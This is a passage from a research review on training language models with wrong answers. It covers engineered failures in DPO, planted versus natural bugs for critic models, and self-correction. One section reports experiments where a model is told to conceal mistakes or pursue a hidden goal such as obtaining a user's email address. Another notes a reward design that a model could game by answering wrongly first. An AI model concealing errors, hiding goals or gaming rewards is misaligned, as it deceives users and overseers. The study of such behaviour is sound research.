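The gains over RL in the table are small, at 0.24 to 0.55 points. The 2.03-point improvement in the paper's abstract matches PNS's lead over imitation of wrong reasoning on the 7B model, where PNS beat RL alone by only 0.46 points. On the five mathematics benchmarks, PNS beat RL by 0.3 to 0.5 points on average. The results have no error bars, so chance could explain gains of this size on any one model.

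The imitation baseline comes from *Learning from Mistakes* (2026). Xueyun, Ma and colleagues used wrong solutions in supervised fine-tuning because many of the intermediate steps are valid, and they reported better results outside the training domain. Their method makes the failures more likely, so it doesn't use them as a negative training signal.

The most useful comparison is with ordinary sampled failures, because both DPO runs take their chosen responses from the target model's own correct solutions. PNS did better by 1.03, 4.41 and 0.76 points. Some of the gap reflects harm from the sampled failures. After training on them, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama both scored 21.2 percent on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give about 25 percent. Either lost knowledge or damage to the answer format could explain such a low score. On mathematics alone, PNS still led by 0.6, 3.3 and 1.1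 points.

Di and colleagues say the ordinary failures came from rejection sampling, but they don't say which model wrote them. Rejection sampling here usually means sampling from the model being trained and keeping its wrong answers. If they did this, training on external failures made to look right worked better than training on the model's own failures. But they also sampled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to calibrate the reward model. If they used those samples as the ordinary failures for every model they trained, Llama and the 3B model trained on external failures in both runs.

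The generator began as the same model as the 7B target, so PNS may have been close to what that target would write. Llama, the only target from another family, gained least from PNS compared with both RL and ordinary failures, which would fit an advantage from being in the generator's family. But the 3B model gained slightly more than the 7B one, and three targets are too few to establish a pattern.

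### Removing the reward for plausibility

Di and colleagues got better evidence about plausibility by removing parts of the generator's reward. They then used DPO to train the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the failures from each version of the generator, without reinforcement learning first. The table shows each resulting model's average score on the five mathematics benchmarks.

| Rejected responses | Average |
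|---|---|
| No DPO | 33.28 |
| Full reward | 34.53 |
| No reward-model score | 32.32 |
| Reward-model score not rounded | 32.34 |
| No format condition | 31.54 |
| No requirement that the answer be wrong | 26.99 |

Without the reward-model score, the reward still required wrong answers in the right format but did less to encourage convincing ones. DPO on the resulting failures left the target slightly worse than before. Since every generator started from the same model as the target, a difference in authorship can't easily explain the 2.2-point gap. The full reward rounds the reward-model score to one of eleven levels. Without this rounding, the generator could raise its reward through tiny differences in score that did not reflect better reasoning. The large drop in the last row probably comes from DPO penalising correct solutions among the rejected responses.

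The ablation still can't separate plausibility from likelihood. A solution that resembles a correct one may also have a higher probability under the target model, and the researchers didn't report these probabilities. Their main evidence that PNS is plausible is circular, because it comes from the same reward model that the generator was trained to score well on. An automatic annotator found that ordinary failures mostly contained logical errors, while PNS mostly contained knowledge errors, such as a misapplied theorem. PNS may therefore teach the model different things from ordinary failures, as well as harder ones.

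### Near misses and random wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested plausibility on multiple-choice questions. They trained two copies of Mistral-7B, one on correct answers and one on wrong answers. To answer a question, their system subtracts the second model's log-likelihood from the first's and picks the option with the highest result:

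$$\text{score}(a) = \log p_{+}(a \mid q) - \log p_{-}(a \mid q)$$

On ARC, a set of school science questions, the model's accuracy was 60.0 percent before training, 66.3 percent after training on correct answers, and 81.2 percent after training on both correct and wrong answers. Most of the gain came early, with nearly 15 points added when the number of wrong answers increased from 64 to 128. Hamdan and Yuret concluded from this that the wrong answers brought out knowledge the model already had.

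They then varied how plausible the wrong answers were. A near miss was one of the question's own wrong options, such as "salt water" for "Which substance is a compound?" An irrelevant answer came from another ARC question, and an unrelated one, such as "is playing the piano", came from a different benchmark. The more plausible answers worked better, but even the unrelated ones raised accuracy to about 70 percent.

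This result supports the use of near misses only for telling right answers from wrong ones. The second model imitates wrong answers, and no training step makes them less likely in a model that writes text. The near misses also had an advantage because the wrong options in the test were of the same kind. Mistral already rated plausible wrong answers about as likely as correct ones, so the near misses were both hard to reject and close to the model's own predictions.

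Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, used similar wrong answers but got a different outcome. They trained models to write out answers to medical exam questions. For DPO, they picked each rejected response at random from the question's three wrong options. The table shows the percentage of model answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Model | No training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO with random wrong options |
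|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 56.0 | 68.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5 | 77.5 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5 | 57.0 | 64.0 |

DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning for two of the three models. On a measure of word overlap, which gives credit for partly correct answers, it did worse for all three, though only slightly for Phi-3-mini. Tanna and Jindal blame the random choice of options, arguing that a model with strong medical knowledge learns little from arbitrary wrong answers. However, Hamdan and Yuret also chose randomly among a question's wrong options, which they treated as near misses. The clinical study had no DPO run with deliberately confusing options, and each DPO result comes from a single training run. The study therefore shows that this way of making pairs can fail, but not whether harder options would have succeeded.

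Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025) compared hard failures with random ones in *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*. They took both from the same pool of solutions, most likely written by a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models. In one hard failure, a customer buys four notebooks at 3 dollars each with a 10 percent discount and pays with a 20-dollar bill. The solution correctly calculates the price as 10.80 dollars but then subtracts the undiscounted 12 dollars from 20.

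On GSM8K and MATH, models trained on hard failures scored 1.6 to 3.0 points higher than models trained on random ones. Training on random failures lowered all three models' scores on MATH. Each setting was run several times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a program that checked for flaws also influenced which correct solutions were chosen and gave some pairs more weight. The selection rule favoured failures in which the model was confident, so the hard failures may also have been ones the model was more likely to produce.

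*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar contrast between failures sorted by hand. Adding one nearly correct failure per prompt raised two performance measures by 2.02 and 3.92 points, while adding a clearly invalid one lowered them by 0.52 and 4.03. Both conditions used the same number of failures, so the difference must come from the failures' content, but their likelihood could again have varied with that content.

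### A second agent that practises failing

*Co-Evolving Agents* (Jung, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to agents that complete tasks over many actions. A target agent learned to shop on a simulated website, carry out science tasks and query databases. A second agent, the failure agent, trained only on failed attempts and learned to prefer those with higher partial rewards. Both started from the same fine-tuned model and took turns training, so the failure agent's mistakes could change as the target improved.

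In one task, the agent must buy a machine-washable curtain of a given size for under 60 dollars. The baseline agent bought an early search result without checking that it was washable, and received a reward of 0.50. The failure agent compared products and checked the requirements but still failed, with a reward of 0.75. The target then trained on expert attempts paired with failures from both agents, and on pairs in which one failure was better than the other.

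For Llama 2 7B, this raised average rewards by 3.7 to 6.5 points over a baseline that paired expert attempts only with the target's own failures. To check whether any second agent would help, the researchers replaced the failure agent with one trained to succeed. On the shopping task, the target's average reward was 62.8 with that agent and 66.7 with the failure agent.

Difficulty is only one possible reason for the gain. On the shopping task, failures with a reward above 0.6 rose from 22.7 to 25.0 percent of attempts, but easier failures increased more, from 25.9 to 35.4 percent. The failures also became more varied. The target model's own failures stayed in the training data throughout, so the experiment supports adding engineered failures to them but doesn't test replacing them.

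### Harder failures or closer ones?

Engineered failures may work because they are hard to tell from correct solutions, or because they are close to what the target model would write itself. The comparisons by Di and Lu and in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* fit the first explanation, since less convincing failures often did harm. They also fit the second if the target model was more likely to write the convincing failures.

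*Rolling With Resistance* (2026) provides evidence for the closeness explanation from a counselling model. After DPO on scripted failures alone, the model ranked nearly 80 percent of the training pairs correctly, but its replies didn't change. Training had widened the margin between good and bad replies by making ones the model already avoided even less likely. The replies changed only after the developers added the model's own failures to the training data. Plausibility doesn't obviously explain this result, though the scripted replies may also have been easier to recognise as bad.

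Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, engineered the flaw while keeping the text on-policy. The model writes a solution and then an instruction to reason badly on that problem, for instance as a "careless reasoner". Training compares each token's probability with and without the instruction:

$$G_t = \max\big(0,\; \pi_{\text{careless}}(y_t) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\big)$$

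Pei and colleagues penalise only tokens that carelessness makes more likely, which leaves most ordinary grammar unpenalised. For a token of probability $p$, the penalty lowers the logit in proportion to $G_t\,p(1-p)/(2-p)^2$. This effect is strongest at $p = 2/3$ and weakens for tokens that are almost certain or very unlikely. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, without any correct answers in training. An engineered signal can therefore help even when the target model writes every penalised token, but Pei and colleagues did not compare it with convincing failures from another model.

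The code experiments by Cai and colleagues fit neither explanation well. Less likely failures from the same source worked better, which contradicts the closeness account, and failures from much smaller models worked better than the target's own, which were often nearly correct. The results of Setlur and colleagues suggest a possible way to reconcile these findings. Near misses may carry the most useful information at the point of error, but penalising the whole solution can cancel the benefit by making correct steps less likely. If so, cutting failures off at the error should improve training on near misses more than training on obvious failures. Neither Cai nor Di tried this.

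An experiment that separates difficulty from closeness would have to vary them independently. The experimenter could collect wrong solutions to each problem from several models, including the target. For each solution, they could measure its probability under the target, both overall and at the point of error, and how often independent judges mistake it for a correct solution. None of these judges could have been used to train a generator. The solutions could then be split into four training sets, one for each combination of convincing or obvious and likely or unlikely. The prompts, chosen responses, lengths and loss would stay the same across the sets.

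Both convincing sets should work better than the obvious ones if difficulty matters, and both likely sets should work better than the unlikely ones if closeness matters. Comparing the target's own failures with other models' failures inside each set would show whether authorship has its own effect. Huo and colleagues used a similar matching design for reinforcement learning, varying remoteness while holding sample quality and the size of the learning signal fixed. They found that remoteness itself can amplify harmful updates, but they did not vary how convincing a failure was.

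The convincing but unlikely set would be the hardest to fill, because convincing failures are usually likely ones too. One solution is to start with another model's subtle mistake and have the target reword it without correcting it, which should make the text more likely. An easier test would repeat the PNS experiment with a second generator built on Llama and trained with the same reward. If closeness explains the gains, the Llama target should learn more from the Llama generator and the Qwen targets more from the Qwen one, provided judges find the two generators' failures equally convincing.

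## Critics and confessions trained on planted or natural errors

A model can also learn from a wrong answer by learning to find the flaw, correct it or admit to it, which need not make the model less likely to give that answer. The flaw may be planted, meaning a person or program added it to existing work, or natural, meaning a model made it while trying to answer correctly. Natural errors better match what a critic has to judge in use, but whoever plants an error knows exactly what is wrong.

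### Why the gradient arguments change

Training on written critiques minimises the loss

$$-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)$$

where $c$ is the critique. The question $x$ and the flawed answer $y$ are only inputs, so an error the model would make once in a million attempts counts as much as its most common mistake. If the developer uses reinforcement learning instead, bad critiques do get a negative gradient. The earlier arguments then apply to the critiques, which the critic usually samples itself, and not to the work under review.

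What matters more is whether the errors in training prepare the critic for those it will meet. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of cases in training, $\nu$ the distribution in use, and $\ell(x,y)$ the chance that the critic misjudges a case. If no case is more than $C$ times as common in use as in training, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[\ell] \le C\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\ell]$$

With $C = 5$, a critic that misjudges 2 percent of its training cases misjudges at most 10 percent in use. If some natural errors never appear among the planted ones, no finite $C$ exists and the bound gives no guarantee. Ross and colleagues' argument about imitation learning applies directly, because the flawed answer is the situation in which the critic has to act. That argument favours training critics on natural errors. However, the bound assumes correct training labels, and natural errors are often hard to label.

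### Bugs planted by contractors

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used planted errors to train CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviews code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three tries, but didn't strictly enforce this.

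A bug that the critic misses with probability $q$ passes this check with probability $1-(1-q)^3$, which is 27 percent for $q = 0.1$ and 88 percent for $q = 0.5$, so the check removes many of the easy bugs. The bugs did not come from ChatGPT, but the check favored those the current critic tended to miss, and the researchers updated that critic twice during data collection.

The same contractors then compared several critiques of the edited code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to score highly on it. They also trained classifiers to tell edited code from original code, because a critic might learn to recognise traces of the editing instead of the bugs. Small classifiers struggled. Larger ones did better, though perhaps because they recognised the bugs themselves.

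The researchers also trained critics without planted bugs, using only comparisons of critiques of unedited code. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The evidence is limited because GPT-4 rather than the contractors graded this test, and the paper gives no figures.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that noisier labels were responsible. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary low-rated code was better. They agreed significantly more often when the code had a planted bug and they could read a description of the bug. They also agreed more on whether a critique mentioned that bug than on vaguer questions, such as whether the critique contained nitpicks.

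Suppose each contractor independently picks the better of two critiques with probability $a$. Two contractors then agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, and the number of votes needed to establish which critique is better grows roughly as $1/(2a-1)^2$. Lowering $a$ from 0.9 to 0.6 would reduce agreement from 82 to 52 percent and require about 16 times as many votes.

The experiment didn't compare planted and natural errors with equally good labels. Leaving out the planted bugs also removed their descriptions and left many answers with no serious bug to find. Planted errors always come with labels, but natural errors can be labeled too once somebody has found and described them. A fairer test would train a critic on natural bugs that reviewers had already described. The researchers had a set of these but used it for evaluation.

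On that set of natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63 percent of the time, to human ones and to ChatGPT's alike, so training on planted bugs helped with natural ones. But CriticGPT normally used a search step that made its critiques longer and more thorough. Without that step, its advantage over ChatGPT was smaller on natural bugs than on planted ones. This was because CriticGPT had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs, as one would expect from poor coverage.

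The researchers caution that planted bugs are quite different from natural ones, and they suggest training models to plant subtle errors more like those a model would make. In a separate test on natural failures, contractors saw one passing and one failing solution to a hard programming problem, and an early critic's comments did not significantly help them pick the passing one.

### Planted bugs can be harder or easier

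In the OpenAI tests, the contractors' planted bugs were more severe than the natural bugs, and human reviewers found the planted ones harder to catch. This is partly a selection effect, because a person had already noticed every natural bug in the test set.

Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, found the opposite in code for hardware designs. Twelve models reviewed two versions of each of 42 designs, one with a natural bug from a code-writing model and one in which a program had changed a single operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a changed operator is easy to see, while a natural bug sits in code that otherwise looks right. How someone plants a bug therefore matters a great deal, since the OpenAI contractors, unlike this program, were trying to fool a critic.

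Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, compared bugs that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 introduced deliberately with bugs it introduced by accident. In one condition, they told the model to insert a bug into a software project. In the other, they told it to add a feature and kept the cases in which the new code broke an existing test. They then trained Qwen3-32B on about 1,200 of Claude's successful repairs of each kind of bug.

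Before this step, Qwen solved 49.9 percent of the 500 problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Training on repairs of deliberate bugs left the score at 49.9, while training on repairs of accidental bugs raised it to 51.9. This is weak evidence that natural errors are better for training. The accidental bugs involved changes to more files (4.2 on average, compared with 1.3 for the deliberate ones) and were harder for Claude to repair. The two-point gain could also be chance, and a 14-billion-parameter model fell from 41.1 to 40.4 after training on repairs of accidental bugs. None of the bugs were mistakes by the model being trained.

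*OS-Oracle* (2025) includes a more direct comparison, using critics that judge an agent's actions on a computer screen. The developers trained two critics, each on 50,000 correct actions and 50,000 incorrect ones. GPT labelled the incorrect actions for one critic, while those for the other were synthetic. The critic trained on synthetic errors clearly did better. More reliable labels could explain this, because the synthetic actions were built to be wrong, while GPT may mark a correct action as wrong. The two sets also contained different errors, which could explain the result too.

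Scoring critics against a known set of planted errors can penalize them for finding real ones. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a test with 150 planted errors in which any other defect a reviewer correctly found counted as a false positive. Using such scores as rewards would train a critic to ignore real defects. McAleese and colleagues reduced this risk by having contractors also rate whether critiques missed other serious problems.

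Whoever plants the errors also decides how common each kind is. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) built 20,000 examples to train a model that scores each step of a logical argument. It kept confusions of "and" with "or" relatively frequent because the problem templates naturally produce them, but a model solving the problems might make quite different mistakes.

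### Confessing to a wrong answer

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Chaurasia, Tan and Li compared external errors with a model's own while keeping the questions and wording the same. They studied self-report fine-tuning, which was introduced in an earlier paper, *Spilling the Beans*. In each training conversation, the model answers a factual question and the user asks whether it lied. Half the answers are false, and the model learns to admit the false ones and stand by the true ones.

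The researchers sampled ten answers from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, for each question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They kept the questions the model answered correctly 40 to 80 percent of the time. In the external condition, the false answer was an option the model had never chosen, while in the on-policy condition it was a wrong answer the model had given.

| Test | Trained on external errors | Trained on own errors | Before training |
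|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination under pressure to conceal, in points | 48 | 5 | 5 |
| Errors on questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly | 48% | 11% | 9% |
| Rejects a wrong answer it would never give | 89% | 89% | – |
| Rejects a wrong answer of its own | 27% | 47% | – |

Discrimination is how often the model confesses after a wrong answer minus how often it confesses after a right one. In this test, the model had instructions to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake. Without that pressure, even the untrained model readily admitted wrong answers, and both trained models still did so under a milder instruction to defend the answer. The test had only 100 questions, but a gap of 43 points is too large for the choice of questions to explain.

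Training on external errors also worked better in a test very different from the training data. The model acted as a tutor with a hidden goal, such as getting the user's email address, and the researchers then asked it whether it had a hidden goal. The model trained on external errors scored almost perfectly, while the one trained on its own errors did much worse.

Training on external errors also greatly reduced factual accuracy. The model trained this way gave wrong answers to 48 percent of factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, compared with 11 percent for the model trained on its own errors and 43 percent for the original recipe. The post gives the untrained model's error rate as 9 percent in one place and "essentially 0%" in another, so training on the model's own errors added either 2 or about 11 points. The researchers ran this test only on versions that had learned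 from free-form answers, so the gain in honesty and the loss of accuracy may not come from the same trained models.

Chaurasia and colleagues attribute the damage to the false answers in the first turn. The method trains the model both to give these answers and to confess to them, and they report that it is ineffective without training on the false answers. The gradient arguments therefore apply again with the sign reversed, and the gradient that raises an answer's probability is strongest for answers the model would almost never give. External errors require a much larger change than the model's own, and they teach the model a general habit of giving answers it has reason to think are false.

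It is unclear why external errors transfer better, and the researchers' tests did not support two possible explanations. One was that the model believes its own mistakes and so never learns to confess a known falsehood. To test this, they trained one version of the model on wrong answers it gave 13 percent of the time on average and another on wrong answers it gave 65 percent of the time, matching the questions for difficulty. Both versions did about equally badly on the hidden-goal test. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the two sets of answers differ by only 1.6 units of log-probability. An answer the model gives one time in a thousand is nearly 5 units below the 13 percent set.

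The other explanation was that the model had learned a narrow reflex to reject its own answers. If so, it should have accepted wrong answers from elsewhere, but it rejected them as often as the other model did. It also rejected its own wrong answers more often, even though its honesty transferred less.

Both results may have occurred because the external condition contained lies, while the on-policy condition contained honest mistakes. Concealing an error or a hidden goal, as in the tests, is more like lying than making an honest mistake, so the external data may have been closer to the tests. The post doesn't test this explanation. All the results come from one model, mostly with one random seed, so another training run might change the size of the gap.

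### Correcting a first attempt

A model's own errors were more useful than errors from elsewhere for teaching it to correct itself. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied models that answer a problem twice. Between the attempts, the model is told to fix any mistake, but not whether there is one.

The researchers first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on fixed data. They paired its wrong solutions to MATH problems with correct ones and trained it to turn one into the other. The model became better at correcting solutions from its original version, even slightly on new problems, but worse at correcting the solutions it wrote after training. The failures were on-policy when training began but became off-policy as training changed the model.

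A test on code shows the same contrast. The table's second column gives the share of another model's wrong programs that each version could repair. The other columns give each version's accuracy on new problems before and after it tried to correct itself.

| Training | Repairs of another model's programs | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 53.7 | 56.7 | +3.0 |
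| Fixed pairs | 59.8 | 56.1 | 54.3 | −1.8 |
| SCoRe | 60.6 | 52.4 | 64.6 | +12.2 |

SCoRe, developed by Kumar and colleagues, trains a model on its own fresh attempts. SCoRe and training on fixed pairs worked about equally well on another model's errors, but only SCoRe helped the model correct its own. The tests differed in more than the source of the errors, because every program in the repair test was wrong, while in self-correction the model also had to decide whether to change anything. The model trained on fixed pairs corrected 4.3 percent of its own programs and broke 6.1 percent.

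Fresh samples alone were not enough. With ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt, the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it almost unchanged, which can earn as much reward in training as real correction. SCoRe therefore begins with a stage that rewards the second attempt while a KL penalty keeps the first close to the original model's. The next stage trains both attempts and gives the second a bonus:

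$$\alpha\,\big(r_2 - r_1\big)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. With $\alpha = 2$, changing a wrong answer to a right one adds a bonus of 2, and the reverse subtracts 2. The total reward would be 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, but only 2 for two right answers, so a model could in principle get more reward by answering wrongly first. This doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0 percent with or without the bonus.

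On MATH, the second attempt improved accuracy by 4.4 points with the full SCoRe method, 2.6 without the bonus and 2.2 without the first stage. Some of the benefit therefore came from SCoRe's design rather than the source of the errors. Kumar and colleagues also found that adding first attempts by the original model could help substantially, especially when training data were scarce, so some stale failures were useful alongside fresh ones.

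In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach self-correction with planted errors. They trained three small models to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudokus step by step. In a fifth of the training solutions, a program inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The loss left out the wrong step, so training did not directly make it more likely, as confession training does.

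The program imitated natural errors, such as forgetting to carry a digit. In multiplication, it reproduced more than 95 percent of each model's natural errors exactly within 10,000 tries. Even so, the trained models recognised natural errors much less often than planted ones. The natural errors in this test came from a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
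|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Qwen didn't always fix the errors it detected. In multiplication, it corrected 99 percent of planted errors but only 40 percent of natural ones, and it sometimes flagged its own mistake and then repeated it.

Wu and colleagues conclude that planted errors must match a model's natural errors much more closely, including the context in which they occur. Their coverage measure could miss a mismatch, because it counted an error as covered even if the program produced it only once in 10,000 tries. Natural errors also tend to occur at steps that are hard for the model, while the program chose steps at random, so the model may have missed natural errors because it couldn't do those steps. The Sudoku results make this less likely to be the whole explanation, since checking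 a Sudoku move is much easier than finding one. The researchers never trained a model on its natural errors, so the experiment shows that planted errors transferred poorly but not that natural ones would have worked better.

### The same error in someone else's message

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, held the error fixed and changed only who appeared to have made it. In one condition, the mistake was in the user's message. In the other, the same mistake was at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. If $A_{\text{user}}$ and $A_{\text{model}}$ are the shares of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer, the blind spot is

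$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{model}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 60 percent of errors in the user's message and 21 percent in its own reply has a blind spot of 65 percent. The average over 14 models without long reasoning was 64.5 percent, while reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

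This means the models often had the knowledge to fix the error but didn't use it. But the experimenter had inserted the errors in both conditions, so Tsui limits the claim to where an error appears in the conversation, not who wrote it. When Tsui put real model errors in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. Models may not know enough to spot the rest, wherever they appear.

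Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary fine-tuning datasets, which contain almost no examples of a writer noticing and correcting an error. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 solutions from reasoning models, most of which were not about mathematics, reduced the blind spot by 76 percent on average, and from 97 to 35 percent on grade-school mathematics. The errors and corrections in those solutions came from outside the model, so external examples can teach a model to check for errors. This is consistent with the results of Wu and colleagues, because Tsui retested the trained model on errors from elsewhere, while Wu and colleagues tested theirs on errors that nearly the same model had made.

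Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent without any training. But every test case contained an error, so the test could not measure how often the word would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. In the MATH experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the untrained model changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8 percent of problems when it tried to correct itself.

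### When the source of the solution made little difference

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models to write critiques but tested them on solving problems. They took 50,000 questions and solutions from WebInstruct, a collection based on educational websites, and had GPT-4o write a critique of each solution. GPT-4o judged about 44 percent of the solutions wrong.

Training on critiques of WebInstruct's solutions raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.8 to 57.1 percent, and training on critiques of the model's own solutions raised it to 55.1 percent. Three quarters of the two-point difference comes from Minerva, where the model scored 42.3 percent with WebInstruct's solutions and 33.1 percent with its own. On the other five benchmarks, the averages were 60.0 and 59.5 percent.

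Changing the critic had a larger effect than changing the source of the solutions. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the larger GPT-4o as the critic of WebInstruct's solutions, the average fell from 57.1 to 52.0 percent. A critique often explains the correct reasoning, so the model may learn mathematics from GPT-4o regardless of the mistake being critiqued. This might be why the source of the errors had so little effect. The test also did not require the model to find its own errors, so a mismatch between those errors and the ones in training would do less harm than in self-correction.

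The researchers checked 50 of the GPT-4o critiques of WebInstruct solutions used as labels and found inaccuracies in about 20 percent, such as missed errors or objections to correct steps. The trained model also did worse when it critiqued and revised its own answers than when it answered directly, partly because it rejected correct solutions.

### Critics that go out of date

Even a critic trained on a model's natural errors can become outdated, because those errors change as the model improves. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) describes ECHO, a method that trains an agent and its critic together. When the researchers froze only the critic, the agent's final performance was lower. On a simulated shopping task, the frozen critic seemed to work well at first, but the agent's progress slowed later, when its remaining errors were subtler. However, a frozen critic also receives less training,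 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outdated feedback.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) adds that the usefulness of a critique also depends on whether the current model can act on it. The same advice may be too difficult for an early version of the model and unnecessary for a later one. The method therefore alternates between training the critic and training the model. The critic first learns from revisions that the model makes in response to its critiques, and the model then trains with DPO on pairs built from selected revisions.

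*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) combines planted and natural errors in one system. An agent plants bugs in software projects and learns to repair them. When a repair fails, the code it leaves behind becomes a new bug for training. These later bugs are the agent's own mistakes, and no human needs to label them if tests can judge the next repair.

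## Overfitting to current failures and learning new ones from outside

A model's current failures are only some of those it could produce, so training on them can fall short in three ways. Suppressing one failure can make another more likely. Failures too rare to appear in the samples provide no training signal, and the signal weakens as the model's better and worse answers become more similar. Failures from elsewhere can help with some of these problems, but they can also teach the model things it would never have written itself.

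### When one failure replaces another

In the earlier four-answer example, penalising a rare failure made the model's usual failure more likely. DPO can make the chosen response less likely along with the rejected one, and *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes where the lost probability can go. The shift does little harm if the probability moves to a response with the same meaning, but it can also move to one with the opposite meaning. In safety training, probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied with unsafe requests.

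Fresh samples help to correct this. Suppose a model gives failure A 60 percent of the time, failure B 30 percent and a good answer 10 percent. If training eliminates A and the other two stay in the same ratio, B rises to 75 percent. The next round of training on new samples would then mostly penalise B. A developer who reuses the original batch, where A is twice as common as B, would mainly penalise a failure that no longer occurs. Fresh sampling won't help if the labeller doesn't recognise B as a failure.

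### Failures too rare to sample

If a failure has probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. For that chance to reach 95 percent, the developer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers, this comes to about 30,000 samples. Seeing it at least ten times with the same confidence takes about 157,000 samples.

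Training usually draws far fewer samples per prompt. Zhu and colleagues drew eight answers to each mathematics problem, so the chance of seeing such a failure on any given problem was less than one in 1,000. If the failure can occur on every problem, one pass over their 7,500 problems would still produce about six examples. Sampling therefore mainly misses rare failures that depend on particular prompts.

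A deployed model may answer far more requests than its developers can test. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests would occur about 100 times in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates such risks from each query's chance of producing a given behaviour. The highest chances found in a test grow predictably with the number of queries, which allows forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as were tested. A forecast can warn developers about a failure, but they still need examples of the failure to train against it.

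Another source may supply failures that the model rarely produces itself. If a different model makes the same mistake once in 100 answers, 299 samples from it give a 95 percent chance of seeing the mistake. However, tapering would give each example a weight of only about 0.01, so the average update would be no larger than with on-policy sampling, though it would vary less. Developers can also search for prompts that make their own model more likely to fail, which keeps the failures on-policy.

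### When good and bad answers grow alike

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself, and then trains with DPO on the best and worst. The updated model repeats the process. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the worst answers improve along with the best. Over four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the scores GPT-4o-mini gave them shrank to about a ninth of its original size.

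The researchers connect this to the DPO gradient. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, they prove that

$$\big\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big\rVert \le C\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$$

As the representations converge, the upward and downward pushes cancel more. The bound forces the gradient to zero only if $C$, which depends on the pair, doesn't grow at the same time. Labels also become noisier as the gap between the two answers' scores narrows. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge picks the better answer 86 percent of the time when the scores differ by 1.8, but only 55 percent when they differ by 0.2.

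In the remedy, the current and initial models each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current model scores all 14. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one. The full method also trains a temporary model on these pairs and uses its answers as chosen responses when they score higher. This doubles the training in each round, so the researchers compared two rounds of the full method with four ordinary rounds.

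With the full method, Llama 3.1 8B won 29.44 percent of its AlpacaEval comparisons, and with ordinary self-rewarding it won 19.69 percent. The method still reached 29.06 percent after four rounds without the temporary model, so most of the gain came from the rejected responses. The table compares this simpler version with ordinary self-rewarding by length-controlled win rate.

| Round | Rejected response from the current model | Rejected response from the current or initial model |
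|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 | 14.35 |
| 2 | 17.00 | 20.96 |
| 3 | 17.54 | 24.75 |
| 4 | 19.92 | 25.73 |

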